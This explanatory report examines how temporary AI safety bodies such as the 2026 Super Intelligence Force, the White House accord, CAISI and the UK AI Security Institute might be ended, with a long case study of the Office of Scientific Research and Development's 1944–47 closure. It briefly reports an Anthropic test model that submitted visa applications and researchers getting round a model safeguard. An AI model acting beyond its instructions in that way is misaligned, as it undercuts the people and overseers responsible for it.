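# Sunset and wind-down provisions for emergency industry-government AI safety bodies

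## What these bodies are, and what ending one involves

An emergency industry-government AI safety body is an organisation that a government and AI companies create to address an urgent problem with advanced AI, and that they initially intend to be temporary. The companies are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Britain set up the first well-known such body in 2023. Activity in the United States increased in the autumn of 2026, when the president signed an accord with six companies and announced a federal task force within five days of each other.

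Such bodies usually do some mix of three jobs. In shared evaluation, a developer gives outside testers access to a model, often before release, and the testers report how it performs on tasks in areas such as hacking or biology. In incident response, the body takes reports of breaches, misuse or models acting outside their instructions, and decides who needs to know and who should act. In coordination, the body gets competing developers to agree on common tests, warnings or safeguards. When the body closes, it leaves behind the testers' access rights and secret test questions, confidential incident reports, and information that companies shared under legal protections that may not last.

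One weakness of this definition is that it depends on what the founders intend, and founders seldom write down that they mean a body to be temporary. Several of the organisations described below fit the definition only in part.

### The parts of an ending

The 9/11 Commission, which closed on schedule, illustrates the main terms. The US Congress created it in November 2002 to investigate the attacks of the previous year. A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a date or condition unless someone acts to renew it. The commission's statute, as later amended, ended it thirty days after it delivered its final report. The trigger is the date, event or finding that starts the closure, in this case the delivery of the report on 22 July 2004. The wind-down is the work of finishing or moving tasks, releasing staff, settling contracts and disposing of records. Congress gave the commission those thirty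 days to conclude its business, including testifying to committees and distributing the report, and it shut on 21 August. Its papers went to the National Archives, which still looks after them as a residual function, meaning a duty that outlasts the body.

Congress set a due date for the commission's report and separately tied the commission's termination to it. With only the due date, the commission could have continued operating after it reported.

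A successor is an organisation that takes over one or more of the closed body's functions. For example, in January 2026 Pam Bondi, then US attorney general, announced an Artificial Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department. On 13 October Todd Blanche, who now holds the post, created a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the new group absorbed the old one and took over its open matters and staff. The founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists "incorporating the work" of the earlier task force among the new group's duties. Few handovers would be easier, since both groups were in the same department and under the attorney general's authority. It would be harder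 for an AI safety body to transfer model access to a different agency, which would require the developers' consent.

### Legal forms and who can end them

The power to end a body depends mostly on how its founders created it. Four forms cover most of the field.

| Legal form | Who creates it | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive task force | A president, minister or agency head | The same official, or the next holder of the office | Super Intelligence Force |
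| Statutory programme | The legislature | The legislature, through a sunset clause, repeal or refusal of money | Testing programme in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and a government, by signature | Any party, for itself, by leaving | White House accord |
| Industry-funded body | Companies, usually as a non-profit | The members or the board, under the bylaws | Frontier Model Forum |

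An executive task force is the quickest of these bodies to create and to end. Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, formed the Director's Initiative Group in April 2025 to look at politicisation and spending in the intelligence agencies. Associated Press' *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year* reports that she ended its work after a little less than a year. Neither decision needed a vote in Congress. Congress does keep one means of control, a rule dating from 1944 that bars a federal agency more than a year old from paying its expenses without a specific appropriation or authorisation by law. The rule constrains a task force less if all its members draw their salaries from other departments.

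A statutory programme takes far longer to create, but a new administration cannot abolish it unilaterally. Legislators can also include a sunset clause in the text that grants the powers, as in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill.

Voluntary agreements seldom end at a single moment. One company leaves or stops sending people to meetings, and the rest have to decide whether the agreement still exists. The bylaws of an industry-funded body determine who has the formal power to end it, but in practice the members who pay most of the budget often decide.

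### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate the federal effort on AI and deal with groups including consumers, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. So the Force is a body of government officials that deals with industry but does not include it.

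Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, writes that Clayton said a report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. But Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. That would make the report due on 12 February 2027.

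Either date is a reporting deadline, and it is unclear whether the charter also ends the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* noted in October that the White House had not released detailed information about the task force, and what the public knows of the charter comes from press accounts. Riley quotes a duty to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while avoiding overregulation. The Hindustan Times describes a proposal to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches and hacking. Neither account mentions an end date, and neither do the long passages of Trump's founding post in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Anyone planning around the Force should treat 12 February as the due date for a document, without assuming that the Force will end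 or continue afterward.

Some of the Force's work is also likely to continue past February. At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which will end when the study is finished, but it also took on tasks with no natural end. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists a system through which laboratories would give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", and a standing committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Michael will build the reporting system, and that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Justice Department's new task force is that department's main contact with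 the Force. If the Force lapsed on delivering its report, laboratories would be sending warnings to a closed office, and the Justice Department would need a new counterpart. A charter can deal with this in a sentence or two by naming who will take over receiving the laboratories' reports.

The Force may still have a default end date. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the president and includes members from outside government generally lapses after two years unless the president or another responsible official renews it. Committees made up entirely of federal officials are exempt. Riley reports that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks will advise the Force from outside. Whether the two-year limit applies may therefore depend on whether those two count as members. It may also depend on whether the Force is mainly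 an advisory body, since it also plans to run a reporting system.

Some critics think the Force is too easy to end. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, according to the Hindustan Times. She is right about the law, because a president who creates a body by announcement can end it the same way, and so can the next president. It isn't clear that a statute would be better, since the protection that kept the Force going in a bad year would also make it hard to abolish once it stopped being useful.

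### The White House accord

The agreement that preceded the Force is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document is not legally binding.

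Each signatory commits to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this work and receives the auditors' reports. The signatories also promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices, which makes the accord somewhat like a joint body. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could each satisfy it in a different way.

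The accord appears to have no provision for its own end. The fullest quotations from it, in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, include no term, review date or withdrawal procedure. The closest passage is "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which describes a possible successor but sets no date and makes nobody responsible for proposing it. The next sentence commits the companies to the controls whether or not the law ever requires them, which suggests that the drafters expected the commitments to last.

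The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that broadly welcomes the accord, says the most salient open question is whether it will last. The major developers may change, and a new laboratory that never signed has no duty to follow it. Cato also suggests that the FTC could pursue a company that fails to live up to its commitments, because they are public. A company may withdraw when it likes, but if Cato is right, one that quietly stops complying while still listed as a signatory could face a charge of deceiving the public. A clause requiring, say, ninety days' public notice of withdrawal would have removed doubt about whether a company had left.

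The administration has since added dates. Officials from the Force met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they settled. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee on compliance. These dates are for starting work, and none of them ends an obligation. They do affect the Force's report, because an auditor hired on the last permitted day will have had only six weeks by 12 February, which is little time to learn whether the accord works and so whether anything should replace it.

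Trump said at the time of the signing that he was considering another body, a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would operate.

### Testing institutes and industry bodies

The older bodies do most of the hands-on evaluation, and they can survive the revocation of a founding document. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute stayed open after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and shifted its emphasis towards standards, national security and American competitiveness.

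CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, provided for testing of major new models before and after release. The government's announcement gave no expiry date, and the work continued through a change of president, policy and name. This continuity is mildly reassuring, but it also suggests that an emergency body may not end when the order behind it does.

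Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest case so far of a temporary AI body becoming permanent. It started in April 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million of public money. By November the government had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Ministers created it without a statute, so they can close it, and the government has since abolished the department that housed it. The 2023 founding paper came closer than most to a review clause. In it, the government promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show a continuing need for the money. But the government named no outside judge and set no date on which failure would mean closure.

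Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry-funded non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum develops common safety practices and gives its members a channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. This report includes it because of that coordinating role, although it isn't a government body and its founders never presented it as temporary. The founding announcement set out priorities for the first year but no end date. The Forum's own rules govern its dissolution, and a government that had come to depend on its information-sharing would have no vote.

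Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed another standards body for frontier AI. The proposed body has no charter or bylaws in force, so its designers can still decide how it would end. The rules they would need depend on how much public authority it received. A club that publishes advice can close when its members stop paying. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, is also funded by its industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can suspend or revoke its registration. An AI standards body modeled on it would need rules for how its members could vote to dissolve it and separate rules for how the government could withdraw its authority.

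## A complete example: closing the Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1944 to 1947

Few AI safety bodies have closed, so anyone planning to close one has to learn from earlier emergency bodies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of America's weapons and medical research in the Second World War, is a useful case because its director planned its closure early and the records survive. Like many AI bodies, it relied on experts from outside government. But OSRD bought research, whereas an AI safety body mostly tests products that companies have built for themselves. OSRD is therefore a better guide to dealing with staff, contracts and successor bodies than to dealing with access to models.

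### What there was to close

OSRD grew out of the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the committee began with eight members and no precedent to follow, and decided at the outset to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing it in government laboratories. A year later Roosevelt made the committee part of a new office, OSRD, with Bush as director and a second committee for medical research.

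At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid employees. By the end of June 1946 it had spent more than $536 million on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts. Its contractors employed far more people than it did. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a contractor that worked on radar, had over 4,000 staff at its peak. OSRD therefore had relatively few officials of its own to release, and most of the wind-down consisted of finishing contracts or transferring them to other organizations.

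Many of OSRD's senior scientists worked unpaid. Bush explained the arrangement to Congress at hearings in May 1945 (House Committee on Military Affairs, *Research and Development*, 1945). OSRD recruited people from universities and industrial laboratories and made them government officials to draw up research programmes. Bush also credited its success to receiving money directly from Congress and reporting directly to the president. He wanted the permanent successor to have the same independence, and much of the trouble that followed was about how much independence a peacetime body should have.

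### From the closure plan to the final order

Bush gave Roosevelt his plan for terminating OSRD in August 1944, about a year before the war ended. *The Postwar Organization of Science*, a chapter in the National Academies Press history of the National Academy of Sciences, is the fullest account of what followed. The Academy, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, was one of OSRD's main contractors and hoped to inherit some of its work. Its history is therefore not neutral, though it quotes the letters at length.

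In a letter of 17 November 1944, Roosevelt called the office a "unique experiment" and asked Bush how the government could organise something similar for peacetime. He wanted to publish what wartime science had learned, continue medical research, support research in public and private organisations, and find talented young scientists. Bush assigned four committees to work on the answer.

Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 8 June his successor, Harry Truman, wrote to the secretaries of war and the navy asking that OSRD continue after the war until the government had a permanent agency for military research. Bush refused on 12 June, and Truman accepted an alternative after they discussed it. But in September, with the war over, Truman told Congress he still wanted OSRD to keep operating until a permanent research agency existed.

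In the end each of them got part of what he wanted. OSRD gave up its work piece by piece, as Bush had intended, but continued to exist in law. Time magazine reported, apparently in mid-1946, that the office had "quietly" gone out of business, though it legally existed for another year and a half. Executive Order 9913, *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947), abolished it at the close of business on 31 December 1947. The order transferred all its staff, property, contracts, records and money to the National Military Establishment, the new joint organisation of the armed services that later became the Department of Defense. It also transferred the director's legal powers, but only so that the military could complete the liquidation. The Establishment was therefore OSRD's liquidator, the office that completes a closure after a body has legally ended.

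The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials kept what remained of OSRD open partly so that a civilian successor could take it over. A 1946 Senate bill would have moved OSRD and its committees into a new science foundation, and a 1947 bill would have given the foundation OSRD's unspent money and remaining contracts. Truman vetoed the second bill in August 1947, and less than five months later he gave what was left of OSRD to the military.

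Closing OSRD also took an order, even though Bush had told Congress that it was bound to go out of existence at the end of the war, and the armed services had planned on the same assumption. "The end of the war" was an imprecise trigger. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan that August, Truman asked for an extension between the two surrenders, and the office legally existed for more than two years after both. OSRD seems to have had no backstop date, meaning a latest date on which it would end regardless of its other triggers.

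### Bush's reasons, and a less generous reading

In his letter of 12 June, Bush gave several reasons why OSRD should not do postwar research. Continuing would break an understanding he had with Roosevelt and the congressional appropriations committee. It would also go against what he called the general principle that "war agencies should not carry on into the peace". These arguments are about keeping promises and would have applied however useful the office still was.

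Bush's next reason was that scientists filled most of the important posts as volunteers, and they had enlisted only for the war. Julius Furer, the admiral who coordinated the Navy's research during the war, also thought a peacetime OSRD was out of the question. In *Research and Development*, a chapter of his history of the Navy Department, Furer (1959) wrote that leading scientists had accepted work they would normally have found uncongenial, and that they would return to their own careers once the pressure was off. His opinion is fairly strong support for Bush's, because he had spent early 1944 looking for ways to keep these scientists working on weapons and so had good reason to hope they would stay.

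Bush gave most weight to conflict-of-interest law. Such laws restrict officials from handling government business in which they or their employers have a stake, and a professor who helped choose OSRD's contractors might well be choosing his own university. Bush wrote that some of the statutes were very old and, on certain interpretations, would practically prevent any government agency that awards contracts from using volunteers. Without volunteers, OSRD could not work as it had during the war. Unlike the scientists' wish to go home, this obstacle could have been removed by Congress changing the law. An AI body that borrows staff from frontier developers would need to check whether conflict-of-interest law allows the arrangement before anyone proposed extending the body.

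Bush told Truman that there should be a permanent civilian agency for military research, and an interim body until Congress created one. He wanted the interim body to be the Research Board for National Security, which the Academy had already set up. If Truman could not accept the Academy in that role, Bush said, it would be better to have no civilian programme of military research for a time and leave the work to the armed services, with a board of advisers reviewing it. Truman chose that option, so the gap in civilian military research was partly Bush's own proposal, which he preferred to extending OSRD.

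A less generous reading is that Bush closed the office partly to create demand for a permanent science agency. Legislators have less reason to replace a temporary body that keeps running, and by June 1945 Bush had a proposal for a replacement ready. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), the report Roosevelt had requested, argued that science was a proper concern of government and proposed a National Research Foundation to support basic, medical and military research. The master copy is dated 31 May 1945, twelve days before Bush refused to continue OSRD. He had kept the contents so confidential that even Frank Jewett, the Academy's president and a close colleague, did not know of the proposal when Bush testified in May.

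The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and there is also evidence against it. Bush submitted his closure plan three months before Roosevelt asked for the report. He also tried to prevent a gap, telling the House committee that he did not want to see "the ball drop between two outfielders" and asking it to let the Army and Navy advance money to the interim board at once. He would hardly have done that if he had been trying to create a shortage. In his memoirs he recalled that some people suspected him of the opposite, of trying to keep his wartime authority in peacetime, and said he was as anxious to leave government as nearly everyone else. His stated reasons seem enough to explain the refusal. He may well have seen that closure would also help his foundation, but if he was counting on this, it worked badly.

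Gross and Sampat warn that the participants who wrote OSRD's history had policy agendas. Their warning applies to Bush's memoirs and, to some extent, to Irvin Stewart's administrative history, *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948), because Stewart had been the office's executive secretary.

### Why the interim successor failed

The Research Board for National Security was supposed to carry military research from the end of OSRD to the start of a permanent agency. In September 1944, a committee under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, recommended that Congress create a permanent research board as an independent federal agency. The committee expected Congress to be slow, so it also recommended that the Academy immediately set up a temporary board of the same name. The two secretaries asked for this on 9 November 1944. By February 1945 the board had forty members,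 half officers and half civilians, with an executive committee of five under the physicist Karl Compton.

The Army and Navy would pay the Academy, a private corporation, from their own budgets, and the Academy would contract with laboratories. The first programme would include an estimated $17 million of research.

The board's supporters disagreed from the start about what it was for. The Wilson committee had agreed by a single vote to seek an early permanent agency. Jewett opposed this because he thought a hastily created agency would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate", and he hoped the Academy's version would prove the best permanent arrangement. The Army agreed with him, partly because it feared losing authority over its own weapons. Most of the Navy's representatives wanted an independent agency, because a future secretary could withhold money from a board funded from the services'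 budgets. Bush supported the board only as a stopgap.

In late March 1945 Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, warned Roosevelt that the board, under the Academy's control, would not be responsible to any part of the government. On 31 March Roosevelt barred the services from transferring funds to the board, so the Academy had to use OSRD and Carnegie money to organise it. Meanwhile the services had drafted contracts with detailed restrictions and patent terms that Jewett considered unworkable.

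Congress then tried to avoid the problem with a House bill of April 1945 that would have appropriated money directly to the Academy. The first draft also exempted the spending from any government audit. Bush told the committee he would accept normal auditing, and the chairman said the exemption should be removed. A later version added an audit and capped the money at $8 million a year.

At the same hearing, Charles Clason, a congressman from Massachusetts, pointed out that nothing in the bill made the board temporary and asked Bush whether he wanted a termination date. Bush answered that "a word or two" should indicate that it was temporary. He guessed that Congress would need about two years to settle the permanent organisation of national defence, but he would not commit himself when Clason tried to treat that as an end date. His forecast was good, since Congress created the National Military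 Establishment in 1947. A two-year limit might have alarmed the board's opponents less, but it would not have answered the objection about who controlled the board.

In late May the Budget Bureau suggested making the board's members unpaid officials of the United States, which would have given the government some authority over them. Jewett refused because the members would then fall under the conflict-of-interest statutes and the Academy would lose its independence. Two weeks later Bush cited the same kind of conflict-of-interest laws as a reason for not continuing OSRD.

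Truman settled the dispute over control in his letters of 8 June, declaring that control over the development of military research programmes had to lie wholly within the government. He was willing to let scientists advise, and in October 1945 he approved a new directive that revived the board without any power to award contracts. Furer wrote that the board had effectively stopped work by then, but according to the Academy's history it planned projects part-time for some months more.

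Even an advisory board proved unworkable. In December 1945 the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, ruled that the services could pay for an Academy committee but that military officers could not sit on it. The Academy knew that without officers the board would have no influence with the services' own research organisations. In February 1946 the services asked the Academy to close the board, and it was formally discharged on 25 March, about sixteen months after the secretaries had requested it.

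The National Academies Press account attributes the board's failure to a misunderstanding of its purpose and of the size of its task. That seems too generous to the founders. Smith and Truman understood the purpose, but objected to putting public money and weapons research under people the president could not direct. The founders had recruited forty members and announced the board to the press before securing funding or the president's agreement about control. OSRD's closure went ahead anyway because nobody had made it conditional on the successor being ready.

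### Where the functions went

The rest of OSRD's work went to many organisations, and how soon each took over its share depended largely on whether that organisation already existed.

| Function | Destination | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic research contracts | The Army's Manhattan Engineer District, and later the civilian Atomic Energy Commission | By March 1943; commission created by a law of August 1946 |
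| Radiation Laboratory's completed projects | Army and Navy | December 1945 |
| Continuing medical contracts | Army Surgeon General (23) and Public Health Service (42) | January 1946 |
| Naval support for outside scientists | Office of Naval Research | August 1946 |
| Remaining contracts, staff, funds and records | National Military Establishment, as liquidator | December 1947 |
| General support for basic research | National Science Foundation | 1950 |

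The medical transfer was the simplest because both recipients already existed. OSRD had let about 570 medical contracts during the war, and on 1 January 1946 Bush transferred 65 of them, covering the long-range work that he thought worth continuing. Forty-two went to the Public Health Service, where Rolla Dyer, the director of what was then the National Institute of Health, took charge of them. The medical committee lasted until January 1947.

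The new owner also changed how research was funded. After the war, the institutes' outside programmes largely went back to grants, which leave the choice of problem and method largely to the researcher and have no fixed timetable. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) records in its notes that Public Health Service officials had fought Bush for control of medical research during the war and had always preferred grants to contracts. The function survived mostly without OSRD's way of directing it, which was probably sensible once wartime needs no longer determined the priorities.

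Atomic research passed from OSRD to the Army and then to a new civilian commission. The Army took over OSRD's contracts by the end of March 1943 and kept the work until Congress decided who should have it in peacetime, so an agency was responsible for it throughout a fierce debate in Congress. The first bill, which followed a draft by Bush and two OSRD colleagues, would have allowed serving military officers to run the commission. Scientists from the atomic laboratories organised against it, and the law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 made the commission civilian, with five full-time members. Carroll Wilson came from OSRD to set up its administration.

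The Office of Naval Research was created on the same day. A group of young scientists in Furer's office had started planning it during the war, with Bush's support. They meant it to work alongside the Research Board and eventually a federal science agency. By early 1947 neither the board nor the agency existed, and the Navy office could fill the gap that OSRD had left.

General support for basic research took the longest to arrange. In July 1945, senators introduced two rival bills for a science foundation within days of each other. Senator Warren Magnuson's bill followed Bush's report and let a board of scientists choose the director. Senator Harley Kilgore's bill made the director answer to the president and gave the public access to all patentable discoveries made with public money. Bush and many leading scientists thought political control would ruin research, but Kilgore and Truman thought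 people who spent public money should answer to elected officials. The same objection had stopped the Research Board.

Senators Kilgore and Magnuson agreed on a compromise in February 1946. In May Representative Wilbur Mills introduced a bill close to Magnuson's original, and Bush told a House hearing that it was better than anything else he had seen. This revived the opposition to Kilgore's approach. The compromise passed the Senate in early July and died in a House committee on 19 July. A year later both houses passed a bill that let the foundation's own members appoint its director, and Truman pocket-vetoed it. In 1948 Congress was busy with inflation, European recovery and an election, and did not act.

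Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, more than four years after OSRD had begun giving up its main programmes. Bush was partly responsible for the delay, because he had refused to extend OSRD and then helped defeat a compromise that might have created the foundation in 1946. If closing OSRD was meant to put pressure on Congress, the armed services' own research funding had relieved much of that pressure by then.

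### Contracts, patents, reports and laboratories

The final order left the practical details to the budget director, and by December 1947 most were already settled. The National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, a guide to the surviving files, shows that OSRD's parts closed at different times. The liaison office's New York branch closed in September 1945. The Engineering and Transition Office, which had worked since 1942 on getting OSRD's inventions into production, closed its Pasadena branch in December 1945 and its Washington headquarters in May 1946. It had been moving finished devices to the services for years, so less remained to hand over at the end.

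The Radiation Laboratory, the largest part of the wind-down by staff, shut on 31 December 1945. It could close cleanly because it existed under a contract between OSRD and MIT, which the parties could end without legislation. Completed projects went to the Army and Navy. The laboratory had its own transition office, with files going back to 1941, and a publications office that was drafting manuscripts in 1945 and 1946. It left a general index to its records, about 35,000 engineering drawings, and invention reports with their supporting notebooks. The notebooks mattered because a patent claim can depend on who had an idea and when.

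Other laboratories continued under new sponsors. The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which had developed a fuze that detonated a shell near its target, moved to a Navy contract and still operates today. A laboratory that kept its team and had a willing customer could survive OSRD's closure even if no single agency took over all of OSRD's work.

Patent work continued well into the wind-down. OSRD's policy gave the government rights in inventions it funded but left the terms open to negotiation, so each contract had to be cleared individually. The Patent Division kept a register of invention disclosures and correspondence about these clearances up to 1947. Furer's list of the Navy's pressing problems as peace approached included protecting the government's interest in wartime inventions and reviewing the classification of a vast number of secret reports. In May 1945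 the Navy created an Office of Research and Inventions, over a year before Congress established the Office of Naval Research.

The archives hold 487 rolls of microfilm of contractors' technical reports, with an index, and 257 feet of contract files. A publications committee worked from 1944 to 1947. University contractors had to keep their contract records for years after settlement and find custodians with security clearances for the classified ones.

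### What the gap cost

Much of OSRD's expertise outlasted it. In 1954 the Academy and its operating arm, the National Research Council, had 36 committees working for the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and almost half originated in OSRD's divisions. Bush went on to chair a joint board that coordinated Army and Navy research.

The government lost a single civilian office that could consider research on weapons, medicine and basic science together and move money between them. Gross and Sampat argue that the United States still has no equivalent, and that one might have helped in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government concentrated on vaccines while dozens of other problems needed research. The Research Board would also have studied how to bring scientists and the armed services together quickly in a future emergency. That work could have led to a dormant reserve of staff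 lists, agreements and equipment kept ready for a restart, but the board closed before it could do much of it.

The clearest harm was that control of federal research grants stayed by default largely with the armed services when Truman vetoed the foundation bill in 1947. According to Time, the Army and Navy were prepared in 1946 to spend between $135 million and $175 million a year on research, including atomic work. All American universities combined had spent about $30 million a year on research before the war. The comparison exaggerates the military's share, because much of its money was for applied work and not all of it went to universities. But the Army alone planned to put a third of its $90 million into basic research, about as much as the prewar university total.

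The Navy's contracts let researchers propose their own fundamental projects, publish the results and go on teaching, although some scientists feared that generals would now choose their subjects. Military funding therefore probably did less harm by restricting individual physicists than by influencing which fields grew and making civilian science more dependent on defence budgets. Nobody can reliably measure that harm, because we can't observe how American science would have developed if the foundation had opened in 1946.

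It is also unclear how much the gap between OSRD's closure and the opening of a science foundation contributed to the failure of civilian oversight. Owens traces that failure to OSRD's own methods. Bush had mobilised quickly by managing research from Washington while private contractors carried it out. Owens argues that this encouraged an uncontrolled spread of arrangements between public agencies and private institutions, which undercut the civilian control Bush wanted after the war. Any agency with money could copy OSRD's contract, and the Navy had begun planning its own research office before OSRD closed. If Owens is right, a science foundation that opened on time would still have had to compete with well-funded military sponsors.

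Owens is probably right about the growth of military contracting, which had other causes besides the closure, including the atomic bomb and the start of the Cold War. The gap matters more for basic research, because the civilian competitor arrived years after universities had signed with the services. By late 1946 so many agencies had taken over parts of OSRD's programme that a foundation seemed to have little left to do beyond some basic research and scholarships.

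## Deciding whether the body should end

The end of the war did not end the need for military and medical research, so other organisations took over most of OSRD's work. Founders of an AI safety body likewise have to ask whether the danger is temporary or only the body set up to address it. A team that handles one breach faces a danger that will pass. A body that tests whether new models could help people make biological weapons will have work for as long as developers keep training stronger models. It can still close, but then someone else has to do the testing. The answer can differ for evaluation, incident response and coordination, so founders should decide on each separately.

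### Reasons to end it

Emergency powers tend to outlive emergencies. The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. Higgs argued that the government takes on new powers in wars and depressions, then gives up some of them afterwards but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and beneficiaries defend the new programmes, courts have approved the powers, and the public has got used to them. The next crisis then ratchets government up from this higher level.

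AI may already provide an example of an emergency power outlasting the emergency. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got round a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, according to TechCentral. The government kept the power to order another shutdown, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient.

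Higgs's argument depends on estimating how large government would have become without each crisis, which nobody can observe. It also concerns powers more than organisations. OSRD closed, but the armed services kept much of the role in funding university research that they had gained during the war. Closing an AI body would do little about the ratchet if its powers passed to a permanent department.

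An organisation can also outlast its purpose by adopting a new one, which sociologists call goal succession. David Sills described this in *The Volunteers* (1957), his study of the American charity that raised money to fight polio through the March of Dimes. The Salk vaccine had proved effective in 1955, but the charity still had a national network of volunteers who valued the work. Sills thought it would probably find another cause, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects and other conditions.

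The US Federal Energy Administration also took on a longer task than its original one. It began in late 1973 as a response to the Arab oil embargo and was meant to regulate fuel for a couple of years until the crisis passed. It then took up the goal of energy independence, and Washington Monthly compared it to a militia that had become a standing army. In 1977 Congress moved its work into the new Department of Energy, which Republicans have often vowed to abolish.

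If a body takes on a new goal, that should require a new decision, because the people who approved the body approved it for something else. The new goal may still be a good one, and many families benefited when the polio charity stayed open. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, shows how easily a second purpose appears. Most of the report is about danger, but the committee also thinks Britain's expertise in testing AI could become a valuable export. That may be a good reason to fund the AI Security Institute (AISI), but it has little to do with the reasons for setting up an emergency taskforce in 2023.

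Collusion is a particular risk for joint bodies. Competing developers that meet to agree on safety tests could also agree to hold back products or write standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet. Antitrust law limits this but may not catch the subtler forms. TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that if only the companies take part, the process will serve their interests and give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". The Cato Institute similarly complains that the White House accord gives smaller companies no say in rules that will eventually govern them. An end date helps somewhat because the members have to justify the arrangement again to people outside it, but it does not undo standards that already favour them.

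A time limit may also help with recruitment, but that is a better argument for short contracts than for a short-lived body. OSRD's scientists had enlisted only for the war, and an employer will more readily lend someone who is coming back. A permanent body can offer the same limited service through two-year posts. AISI has no announced closing date, and a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join.

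### How long agencies last

Much of the case for ending such a body assumes that public bodies rarely close unless someone arranges it in advance. The two best-known studies of American federal agencies seem to conflict on this point.

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and is usually quoted as finding that 148 of the 175 agencies from 1923 had survived. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that most no longer existed by the end of 1997.

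| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies at risk | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 created between 1946 and 1997 |
| Ended | 27 by 1973 | 251 by the end of 1997 |
| Share ended | 15% | 59% |
| Implied yearly death rate | About 0.3% | About 3.8% |

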